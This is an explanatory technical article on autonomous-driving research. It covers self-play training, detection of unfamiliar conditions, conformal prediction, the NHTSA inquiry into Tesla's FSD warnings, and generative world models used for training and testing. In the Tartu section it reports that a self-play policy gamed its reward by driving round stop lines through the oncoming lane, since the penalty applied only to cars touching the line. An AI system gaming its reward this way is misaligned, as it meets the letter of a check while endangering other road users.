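A policy can learn how other vehicles react to it by causing those reactions in a simulator. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene and learn from rewards together. When one copy pulls into a 10-metre gap, the policy learns from how the copy behind responds, whether or not that copy was already slowing down. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

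In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated self-play driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Distelzweig and colleagues give the training time as ten days, which at that rate is about 10,000 years of driving.

The policy learned without any human recordings, yet it achieved the best results so far on three benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the corresponding distance as more than three million km, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. Both figures come from a self-play test, in which the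 tested policy also controlled the surrounding traffic.

Gigaflow varies that traffic by giving each simulated driver its own randomly chosen reward weights, which the policy receives as input. One driver may put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, while another largely ignores them and mainly tries to stay in the middle of the lane. A merging car therefore meets some drivers who give way and others who don't.

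### Traffic made of copies

Without this variety, a self-play policy may learn to drive only among its own copies. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies with fixed reward weights for 100 billion steps. The policies caused almost no collisions among their copies, but about ten times as many among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Longer training brought no steady improvement.

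In 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, one such policy scored 59.5 out of 100 when the other vehicles were copies of it, 46.7 among the rule-based vehicles and 38.8 in replayed traffic. Replay's false crashes probably account for some of the drop from 46.7 to 38.8. The policy did much better than PDM-Closed, which scored 24.0 among the rule-based vehicles. Using the self-play policy only when PDM-Closed found no acceptable plan raised the scores to 48.5 among the rule-based vehicles and 41.7 in replayed traffic.

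Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing this gap, but varied weights don't guarantee that any of the simulated drivers behaves like a person. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise rewards may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also combine self-play with human data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Using human data partly brings back the original problem. *TerraZero* points out that an earlier method of this kind ties the policy to the behaviour in the log, although self-play was meant to explore beyond it.

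### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This was not an exact replication of Gigaflow, as their networks were about a tenth of the size and were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, none of it on CARLA's maps.

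Of the two policies, the one with fewer collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. Much of the gap came from wrong turns, getting stuck, and breaking traffic rules. Most of the red-light violations arose because CARLA and the training simulator penalise a car at different moments. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, however, the car exploited a loophole by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane, since the penalty applied only to cars that touched the line.

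The reward had no term for stop signs, and the policy mostly stopped only when it had to give way. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, the policy gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned a good deal about giving way from being rewarded for avoiding collisions, but a rule that applies even on an empty road needs its own reward term.

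Self-play simulators also simplify the world. According to *SHRED* (2026), pedestrians and cyclists in Gigaflow move by the same equations as cars, so the policy can't learn how a pedestrian steps sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. Earlier self-play policies also received the positions of objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this limit by rendering simple images fast enough for large-scale training.

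Differences in physics also affect how well policies drive. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration. They also varied the friction coefficient, but only between 0.7 and 1.3, so the policies were never trained on surfaces as slippery as packed snow.

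## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

No matter how varied its training, a driving policy will sometimes encounter conditions it can't handle. The car then has to detect this in time and do something safer, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Detection is hard because a neural network gives an output for any input, and its plan for a road in thick dust can look as definite as its plan for a clear road.

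### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same log, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the recordings. The networks learn to produce similar outputs in situations the log covers, but nothing in their training makes them agree elsewhere, so a wide spread in their outputs suggests unfamiliar conditions.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect such situations and to plan in them. Each network $k$ estimates the probability $q_k(y\mid x)$ that a human driver in situation $x$ would take path $y$. The warning signal $u$ is the variance of the logarithm of that probability across the networks, and the planner picks the path $y^*$ whose worst score is the highest:

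$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big],\qquad y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

(The full version also favours paths that end near the destination.) Suppose three networks that have never met a roundabout score two paths:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 | 24.7 |
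| Slowly around the circle | −5 | −6 | −5 | −5.3 | −6 | 0.2 |

The average narrowly favours driving across the island, because two of the networks find that path natural. The worst score favours the circle.

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator. The policies learned from recordings made in one town and then had to drive over hills, through roundabouts and around turns at unusual angles, none of which appeared in the recordings. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

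| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Planning by the worst score doubled the success rate in roundabouts, but the car still failed in 58% of them. Planning by the average score worked about as well, and 40 to 70 runs per column are too few to tell which is better. Another policy, Learning by Cheating, had passed nearly all of CARLA's standard test routes but completed only 8% of the roundabouts.

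To test detection, the researchers collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the variance four seconds before the crash. They found that the variance was a useful warning but the probability from a single network was not. They also let the car request help whenever the variance passed a threshold. CARLA's autopilot then supplied the right path, and the success rate rose as the policy learned from more of these paths.

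Networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistake, because all of them may learn the same misleading cue, such as the dashboard brake light. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out that ensembles that predict what the car will observe next may show no disagreement when a lorry hides another vehicle, because everything in view is easy to predict.

Running several large networks also takes computing power that a car may not have. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead uses one model to generate 128 candidate paths and estimates uncertainty from the spread in their speeds. This method raised the driving score on one benchmark by only 1.7%.

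### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A monitor can also score how unusual a network's internal representation of the scene is compared with those from training. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether such novelty scores predict when the VAD planner would fail. A plan counted as a failure if it strayed from the human's path by more than two metres on average or added a collision. The probability that a random failure scored higher than a random success was 0.50 for one novelty score and 0.53 for another, where 0.5 is chance.

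A small network trained to recognise failures scored far higher, at 0.90, using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Part of its success came from distinguishing turns from straight roads, which are easier. On sharp curves, where the planned heading was most often wrong, no monitor predicted that error much better than chance.

A planner often fails in scenes that resemble its training data, where a detector of unfamiliar conditions can't help. Because the test and training recordings came from the same dataset, these results don't show that a novelty score would miss a snowstorm.

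### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next error that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a developer records 99 drives and, for each one, notes the car's largest error in predicting the position of the vehicle ahead. If the 90th smallest of these errors is 1.8 metres, the largest error on the next drive will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 90%, so the planner can keep that much extra clearance.

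In general, with $n$ recorded scores and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the limit $\hat q$ is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the new score $S_{n+1}$ satisfies

$$P(S_{n+1}\le \hat q)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

If the new drive resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Ninety of those places are within the limit, so the error has a 90% chance of being within it. This holds however poor the network is, because a worse network gets a wider limit.

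"Equally likely" assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Successive moments within a drive are too closely related to count separately. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats each whole session as one unit and assumes that the recorded sessions and a future one are exchangeable.

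A change in outside conditions breaks that assumption. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero and fog doubles their spread, an error limit that held on 90% of clear drives holds on only 59% of foggy ones. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" after a shift. The policy can cause the same problem. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the safety margins changes how the vehicles move, which changes the errors the margins were meant to cover.

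Robust versions allow for a limited shift. If no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, a developer who aims for 95% in the recordings still gets at least 90% after the shift. Rahaman and Deshmukh combine a robust version with a generative model of the changed environment and report safe planning in a simulator. But the developer has to choose how large a shift to allow for before knowing what conditions the car will meet.

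Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over all drives. It could come from 93% on clear drives and 40% on the one drive in 20 that has fog.

### Monitoring visibility directly

A car can also check its sensors for known problems, such as glare, mud or missing lidar returns. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) damaged simulated camera and lidar data in 13 ways, mapped where the damage was, and trained networks to estimate that map from the damaged data alone. The policy then relies less on the damaged regions and more on the rest, so it can still use an image that is partly obscured by mud.

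Compared with an earlier policy that also combines the two sensors, this raised the driving score on long CARLA routes from 32 to 43 with damaged camera images, from 36 to 45 with damaged lidar, and from 25 to 38 with both. The estimated unreliability rose at least threefold for 12 of the 13 kinds of damage but hardly changed for shifted colours. The model also outputs a single uncertainty value that could trigger a fallback, but the researchers did not test it for that purpose or try the system on a real car.

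A vision-language model might judge visibility more flexibly. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 existing models with multiple-choice questions about real recordings in fog, rain and snow. Most chose the cautious action in over 90% of cases but were much worse at judging how well a given sensor could detect an object. Alpamayo 1.5 chose the cautious action 99.6% of the time, but correctly answered 12% of the sensor questions and 42% of the questions about whether a path was safe. A model could produce this pattern by always answering cautiously, which on the road would cause constant needless stops.

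### A day of alarms

Any monitor needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more bad moments but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a car drives for ten hours and checks its conditions once a second, making 36,000 checks. For six minutes (360 checks), the conditions are beyond what the policy can handle. The monitor's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in good conditions and 2 in bad ones. This monitor would reach 0.92 on the measure that Advani and colleagues used, about as good as their best result for VAD.

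| Alarm when the score exceeds | False alarms in the day | Bad seconds missed, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,655 | 57 |
| 2 | 811 | 180 |
| 3 | 48 | 303 |
| 4 | 1 | 352 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor raises a false alarm about every six seconds. At the highest, it raises one a day but misses 98% of the bad seconds. A monitor that does well on a benchmark can be useless in a car because nearly all driving takes place in good conditions.

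Averaging the score over ten seconds helps a great deal if errors are independent from one second to the next. An alarm threshold of 1 would then give about three false alarms a day and almost no misses. But real errors persist, since a low sun that causes an error now will probably still cause one a second later. Averaging also delays the alarm, and a car at 40 mph travels about 180 metres in ten seconds.

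In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold of a driver-alert system so that it misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe situations. If the score compared with that threshold is a poorer measure of danger, the system gives more false alarms but doesn't miss more. To guarantee at most 1% misses, a developer needs at least 99 examples of unsafe situations, and they must resemble the ones the car will encounter.

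### What the car can do next

The mildest response to unfamiliar conditions is to look for a better plan. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* describes a policy that uses a learned world model to search for corrective actions when its normal output begins to fail, and reports recoveries in nuPlan and CARLA. However, the world model learned from the same kind of demonstrations as the policy, so it may be wrong in the same situations.

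A developer can also design the vehicle to hand control to a simpler system. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design that calculates which states a vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches to a separate safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This can work without recognising that a scene is unfamiliar, but only if the system detects the obstacles.

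Slowing down gives the car more time to react and shortens its stopping distance, but it also raises the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose dust limits everyone's view to 50 metres on a dry road, and the driver behind is travelling at 60 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car ahead has slowed to 20 mph, the driver behind has almost exactly enough room to avoid it. If the car ahead has stopped in the lane, the driver behind hits it at about 54 mph.

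Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is unclear whether either car had stopped as a fallback.

Pulling over avoids that danger if there is a shoulder, but the car has to find it and cross to it with the same impaired sensors. In a storm, many cars in a fleet may pull over at once. Suspending the service keeps cars out of the conditions, but the company has to act before the weather arrives, and cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or stop.

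Handing over to a human driver works only if that person is paying attention and has time to understand the scene. If the driver needs five seconds to take control at 65 mph, the car travels 145 metres in that time. If the warning comes only when the cameras no longer show the road ahead clearly, the car may reach an obstacle before the driver takes control.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

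US regulators are investigating late warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) says the car struck and killed a pedestrian in one of these crashes. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) reported that the victim, a 71-year-old woman, had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic after an earlier crash. Tesla settled her family's lawsuit in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

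On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents for review. In the crashes the agency had examined, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

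Tesla told NHTSA that an update to its visibility monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It began developing that update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. NHTSA also noted Tesla's public statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. When the agency upgraded the inquiry, it did not know which cars had the updated monitor. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Even if the count of nine were complete, calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven in poor visibility.

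NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (letter of July 2, 2026) asked Tesla for the monitor's false alarms and missed detections, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training data. It also asked whether changes to reduce needless braking had led to more missed detections, and about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

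The letter also compares a footnote on Tesla's website, which says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, with a company post that said the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla's answers were due by August 12. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The inquiry appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

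## How generative world models create driving scenarios

A generative world model is a neural network that takes recent sensor data and an action by the car, then generates what the sensors would pick up next, usually as video. Developers can use it to produce scenes they have few recordings of, such as floods or drivers on the wrong side of the road.

### Predicting one moment at a time

The model learns a probability distribution,

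$$p(o'\mid o,a)$$

where $o$ is what the sensors have recorded so far, $a$ is the car's action and $o'$ is the next observation. A driving log supplies examples without anyone labelling them, because it contains the video up to each moment, the car's motion and the video that followed. The output is a distribution because one situation can continue in several ways. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, one sample from the model may show the cyclist waiting and the next may show them pulling out.

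To generate a whole drive, a computer samples the next observation, adds it to the history and samples again:

$$p(o_{1:T}\mid o_0,a_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(o_t\mid o_{<t},a_{\le t})$$

In a closed-loop simulation, the policy chooses each action $a_t$ after receiving the images generated so far.

Errors compound in world models too. During training, the model usually predicts from real video, but in a long simulation it predicts mostly from its own output. If it generates a slightly misshapen parked car in one frame, it builds the next frame from the misshapen car. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists this drift among the field's persistent problems.

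### Compressing and generating video

Most of these models first compress the video into latents, much smaller arrays of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the images, and predict those instead of pixels. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving systems. The model's compressor turns 24 frames from one camera, about 31 million numbers, into about 81,000.

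Each cell of the compressed video uses 64 numbers to describe a block of 32 × 32 pixels over eight frames. This compression could lose small objects. If the 960-pixel-wide image spans 60 degrees, a pedestrian 100 metres away is about 14 pixels tall and four wide, so the same 64 numbers may have to describe both the pedestrian and the wall behind them.

A second network, with 8.4 billion weights, generates new latents. It works like a diffusion model, refining random numbers into a scene much as Alpamayo-R1 refines them into a path. In training, a computer mixes the real latents $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

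$$x^{\tau}=\tau x+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real video). The network receives this mixture and has to output $x-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real latents. For a single number with $x=0.8$ and $\epsilon=-0.4$, the mixture at $\tau=0.25$ is −0.1 and the direction is 1.2. Going the remaining three-quarters of the way adds 0.9, which gives the real value of 0.8.

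To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and changes it in 50 small steps, recalculating the direction of change at each one. At first, the noise could turn into many different scenes, so the network outputs an average of the directions toward all of them. Each step rules out some of these scenes, so the finished video shows one future rather than a blur of several.

GAIA-1, the first version of Wayve's world model, used an autoregressive generator, which predicts compressed video one symbol at a time. A separate diffusion network then turned the symbols into images. According to *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), GAIA-1 learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London. GAIA-2 is also autoregressive when it makes longer videos. It keeps about the last second of latents (compressed video), generates the next stretch by diffusion and repeats the process.

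### Telling the model what to generate

GAIA-2 takes the car's speed and the curvature of its path as its action input. Users can also supply three-dimensional boxes that show where other road users should be, labels for the country, weather and road layout, the positions of the cameras, or a text description. During training, each of these conditions was usually hidden, so the network learned to fill in whatever the user leaves out.

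The details a world model fills in can depend on the action it is given. Given only the speed of a car setting off from rest, GAIA-2 generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. This is plausible, because recorded drivers set off when the light changes. But a policy under test may set off for no good reason, and if the light is not yet in view, such a model might generate a green one and hide the mistake. The recorded merges were misleading for the same reason. A starting image that clearly shows a red light leaves the model less freedom to do this.

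### Reconstructing a recorded scene

Reconstruction methods add much less unrecorded content than generative world models do. Gaussian splatting, which RoaD used, represents a scene as many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. A computer renders the blobs from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the two match. It can then render the scene from positions the camera never occupied.

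The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Suppose the fitting process places a piece of kerb 22 metres away when it is 20 metres away in the same direction. The image is still correct from the recorded position. With the 60-degree camera described above, the kerb appears about two pixels out of place when the car is half a metre to the side, and about 15 pixels when it is four metres to the side. Other recorded frames limit such errors, but a car driving straight down its lane collects few views from the side. The recording also has no data for surfaces that were always hidden, such as the far side of a parked van.

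A generative model can fill these gaps with plausible detail, so its errors, such as an invented side street, are harder to spot than a hole in a reconstruction. Some methods combine reconstruction and generation. DriveDreamer4D, which Russell and colleagues cite, generates video along new paths and fits the blobs to both real and generated images.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model that generates both camera images and lidar scans. It is adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes.

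Waymo built its world model on Genie 3 because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate events that no Waymo car has recorded. Further training taught it to produce lidar scans in the format of Waymo's sensors. Waymo can compare generated scans of ordinary streets with real ones. But one of the scenes Waymo shows is a tornado, and it presumably has no real scan of one, so it would be hard to check whether the generated scan is right.

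Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions make the car take a different route or manoeuvre from the recorded one.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the weather or time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

The published examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a tropical street covered in snow. In another, the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. That simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated images. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected.

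Waymo has shown what the model can depict, but not how accurate it is. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real scans, how accurately the generated car follows its commands, or how often the driving policy makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one. Waymo also mentions a more efficient version for long scenes, with a "dramatic reduction in compute", but doesn't quantify it.

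The behavior of other road users is also uncertain. When Genie 3 launched, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reported that it could not yet reliably simulate several agents at once. Waymo's engineers can avoid this problem by scripting the other vehicles, but these don't react to the car. The announcement doesn't explain how vehicles behave without a script.

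Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates Waymo's announcement of the simulations to February 6, about ten weeks before the San Antonio flood incident. Waymo did not say in the announcement whether it had used the simulated flood scenes to train or test its driving policy. Even a realistic picture of a flooded road doesn't determine how deep the water is or what it would do to the car.

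### How Wayve's models compare

Wayve has published much more about how GAIA-2 works than Waymo has about its model.

| | Waymo World Model | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Genie 3's videos, then training for Waymo's sensors | About 25 million two-second sequences from the UK, the US and Germany |
| Generates | Camera images and lidar scans | Up to five camera views |
| Speed | Has a real-time version | Real-time generation still needs too much computation |
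| Published measurements | None in the announcement | Image quality, motion and placement of road users |

The sequences total about 13,900 hours. Wayve's measurements, taken from 1,024 generated samples, don't cover how a policy drives in the generated scenes. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA-2 sometimes produces inconsistent video, particularly in long or complex scenes.

ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion weights and learned from ten times as much data. Wayve designed it mainly for evaluation, including testing what would have happened if a recorded scene had become dangerous.

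### One recorded drive in the snow

Russell and colleagues show GAIA-2 turning one real drive into versions in sunshine, rain and snow, at sunset and at night. Suppose the recording shows a car following a bus down a dry street at 30 mph. The bus stops, and the driver starts to brake 25 metres behind it. The snowy version takes four steps:

1. The compressor turns the recorded video into latents.
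2. A computer mixes in some noise, enough to blot out the look of the road surface but not the position of the bus.
3. The generator removes the noise, with the weather label set to snow.
4. The decoder turns the new latents into video.

With too little noise in step 2, the road stays bare. With too much, the bus may move or disappear.

| In the snowy video | Source |
|---|---|
| The car's speed, path and braking point | The recording |
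| The street, the bus and how the bus moves | The recording, as far as they survive the noise |
| Snow on the road, hidden lane markings, the light | The model, based on other drives |
| Reduced grip | Missing, because the car still brakes as it did on the dry road |
| More cautious driving by other people | Missing, because they still move as they did on the dry day |

The two missing facts matter if a developer uses the video for behaviour cloning, because a policy that copied the dry-road braking point would hit the bus on packed snow.

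The video could still help a policy recognise a bus in falling snow. To teach the policy when to brake, the developer would need a different path as the correct answer, taken from people driving in real snow or calculated from the available grip. The generator would then have to produce new views to match that path.

### Training a policy inside CausalDrive

A policy can also learn by driving inside a world model. Yan, Zheng and colleagues at the University of Macau and the car maker Xiaomi built one for this purpose in *CausalDrive* (2026). The model starts from a single front-camera image and receives the car's path and a text description of how people behave, such as "polite". It has to predict how other vehicles will react because it does not receive their future positions.

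The researchers first trained the model on 1,700 hours of driving video, then added 20,000 clips of interactions between road users. Four-fifths of the clips came from real logs, and the rest came from the CARLA simulator and contained crashes and other dangerous events. CARLA's hand-built physics may therefore strongly influence how the model generates crashes.

To limit compounding errors, the researchers used a method that resembles DAgger. A fast network generates several stretches of video, each continuing from its own earlier output. A slower, more accurate network then starts from that flawed video and provides the training signal for what should come next. The fast network learns to correct its errors. It needs at most four refinement steps instead of about 50 and generates 12.4 frames a second on one data-centre GPU.

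When the car forced its way in front of others, the drivers generated by CausalDrive with the "polite" description gave way in 82% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Vista, an earlier world model. This result shows that CausalDrive follows its instructions, but not how often real drivers would give way.

For training, a separate network scores the generated video for collisions and lane keeping, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. This raised the NAVSIM score of DiffusionDrive, an existing planner, from 88.1 to 90.7.

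| Part of the NAVSIM score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| Time to collision | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Progress | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Comfort | 100 | 100 |

Most of the planner's improvement came from staying on the road and making more progress. Its time-to-collision score did not change, although Yan and colleagues say simulated crashes taught it to drive defensively. Because NAVSIM replays its traffic, the test can't show whether the planner got better at dealing with other drivers. A later version of DiffusionDrive scored 90.3 without CausalDrive.

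### Using a world model for tests

Some unrealistic scenes are acceptable in training, because the developer can test the finished policy elsewhere, as CausalDrive did with NAVSIM. If the test itself takes place in a world model, errors in the generated scenes make the result less accurate. Waymo suggests using its model to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. The accuracy of the answer depends on whether the generated drivers brake as real ones would.

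Yan and colleagues also used CausalDrive to test existing planners such as UniAD. The score was 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 in two other simulators that generate images. They attribute the higher score to fewer false collisions. It could also mean that the generated drivers gave way too easily, and the paper has no results from real roads to settle the question.

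## When a world model's verdict on a policy can be trusted

A policy's score in a world model such as CausalDrive depends on both the policy and the world model, so a developer who tests policies this way needs separate evidence that the world model is accurate.

### Why a learned simulator needs its own test

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the equations for tyres, brakes and sensors, and can check each against measurements. If the simulated car stops in 23 metres and the real one needs 25, they know the error and can allow for it. A world model has no separate braking equation to check. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models in driving, robotics and games. Of the 163 that built a model, only six let other software read the state of individual objects or physical quantities during a run. With most of the others,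 a tester has to work out from the generated video whether the car hit anything.

Recordings also don't show what would have happened after an action nobody took. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which a trusted simulator tests an untrusted policy. Reconstructed scenes are easier to check, at least near the recorded path, because real images of the same street exist.

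Comparing two simulators helps only a little. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a comparison that replaces reconstructed images with generated ones and keeps the policy and the rest of the simulator fixed. If the policy drives differently, at least one set of images is misleading, but the comparison doesn't show which. Zhu and colleagues checked a planner score that takes less computation against results from a world model. The two mostly agreed about which policy did better, but both could be wrong about which would do better on a real street.

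### Half a second before 100 real crashes

Driving logs contain few dangerous moments, and in nearly all of those, someone braked or swerved in time. A world model trained on these logs may therefore learn to predict that dangerous moments end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias. More logs of the same kind would not correct it.

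The researchers took 100 dashcam videos from the MM-AU accident collection in which the recording car crashed. They gave each world model one image from shortly before the impact and the path the car took, but no information about how other road users would move. Reviewers who couldn't see the models' names then judged whether each generated video contained a collision. To measure false alarms, the researchers also used 150 clips without collisions, 50 from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes.

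| World model | Crashes generated, 0.5 s before impact | False crashes, MM-AU | False crashes, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| The researchers' model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

Vista and GEM, two earlier driving world models, generated more crashes as the starting point moved from two seconds before the impact to half a second, but few at any starting point. A single image doesn't show how fast another vehicle is moving, which may explain some of the crashes they missed at two seconds. This is a weaker explanation at half a second, when two vehicles closing at 30 mph are less than seven metres apart.

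In the most common miss, the generated car left the path it was given, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict. A policy under test would then get credit for braking it never chose. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped shrinking or the scene froze. These two kinds of miss accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In Vista's video of one side collision, a van vanished, so the crash didn't happen.

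### Training on accident videos

The researchers trained their own model on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 showed crashes. They also changed the loss to give extra weight to the areas around other road users. A pedestrian may cover only a small part of the image, so an ordinary loss mostly rewards accurate roads and buildings.

The comparison with Vista and GEM doesn't isolate the effect of training on crash videos. The test crashes came from the same collection as the training crashes, so the new model had also been trained on footage similar to the test footage. A version trained only on the collection's ordinary clips would have separated the two effects.

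The false-alarm rate of 8% comes from four clips out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 19%. Even so, the result shows that the model had not learned to add a crash to every video that looked like MM-AU footage. But the collision-free clips showed routine driving. Near misses would be a harder test, because a model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle was very close could do well on both existing tests.

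Accident videos are also a biased sample, because every dangerous moment in them ends in a crash. After the researchers repeated some clips to balance the types of manoeuvre, crashes made up 41% of the training examples. A model trained on these examples might generate too many crashes from situations that real drivers usually get through without crashing.

### Choosing between two plans

The researchers next tested whether videos generated by world models could help choose a safe plan. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies had planned well (a score above 0.9) and the other badly (below 0.2). Each world model generated a video of each plan, and software scored the videos for collisions, progress and comfort. Always choosing the better plan would have given an average planning score of 0.959. Choosing with the new model gave 0.783 and choosing with Vista gave 0.637,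 so the new model picked the better plan in roughly four-fifths of the scenes and Vista in roughly three-fifths.

The next test used real sensor data. A person drove a research van at low speed in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, while others pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. The dummy came from behind a parked vehicle in three of the six trials, and there was snow in two. The researchers took ten moments from each recording, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. At each moment, they used the world models to help choose between carrying on and braking, and counted the driver's own choice as correct.

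| World model | Carried on before the crossing | Braked during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| The researchers' model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

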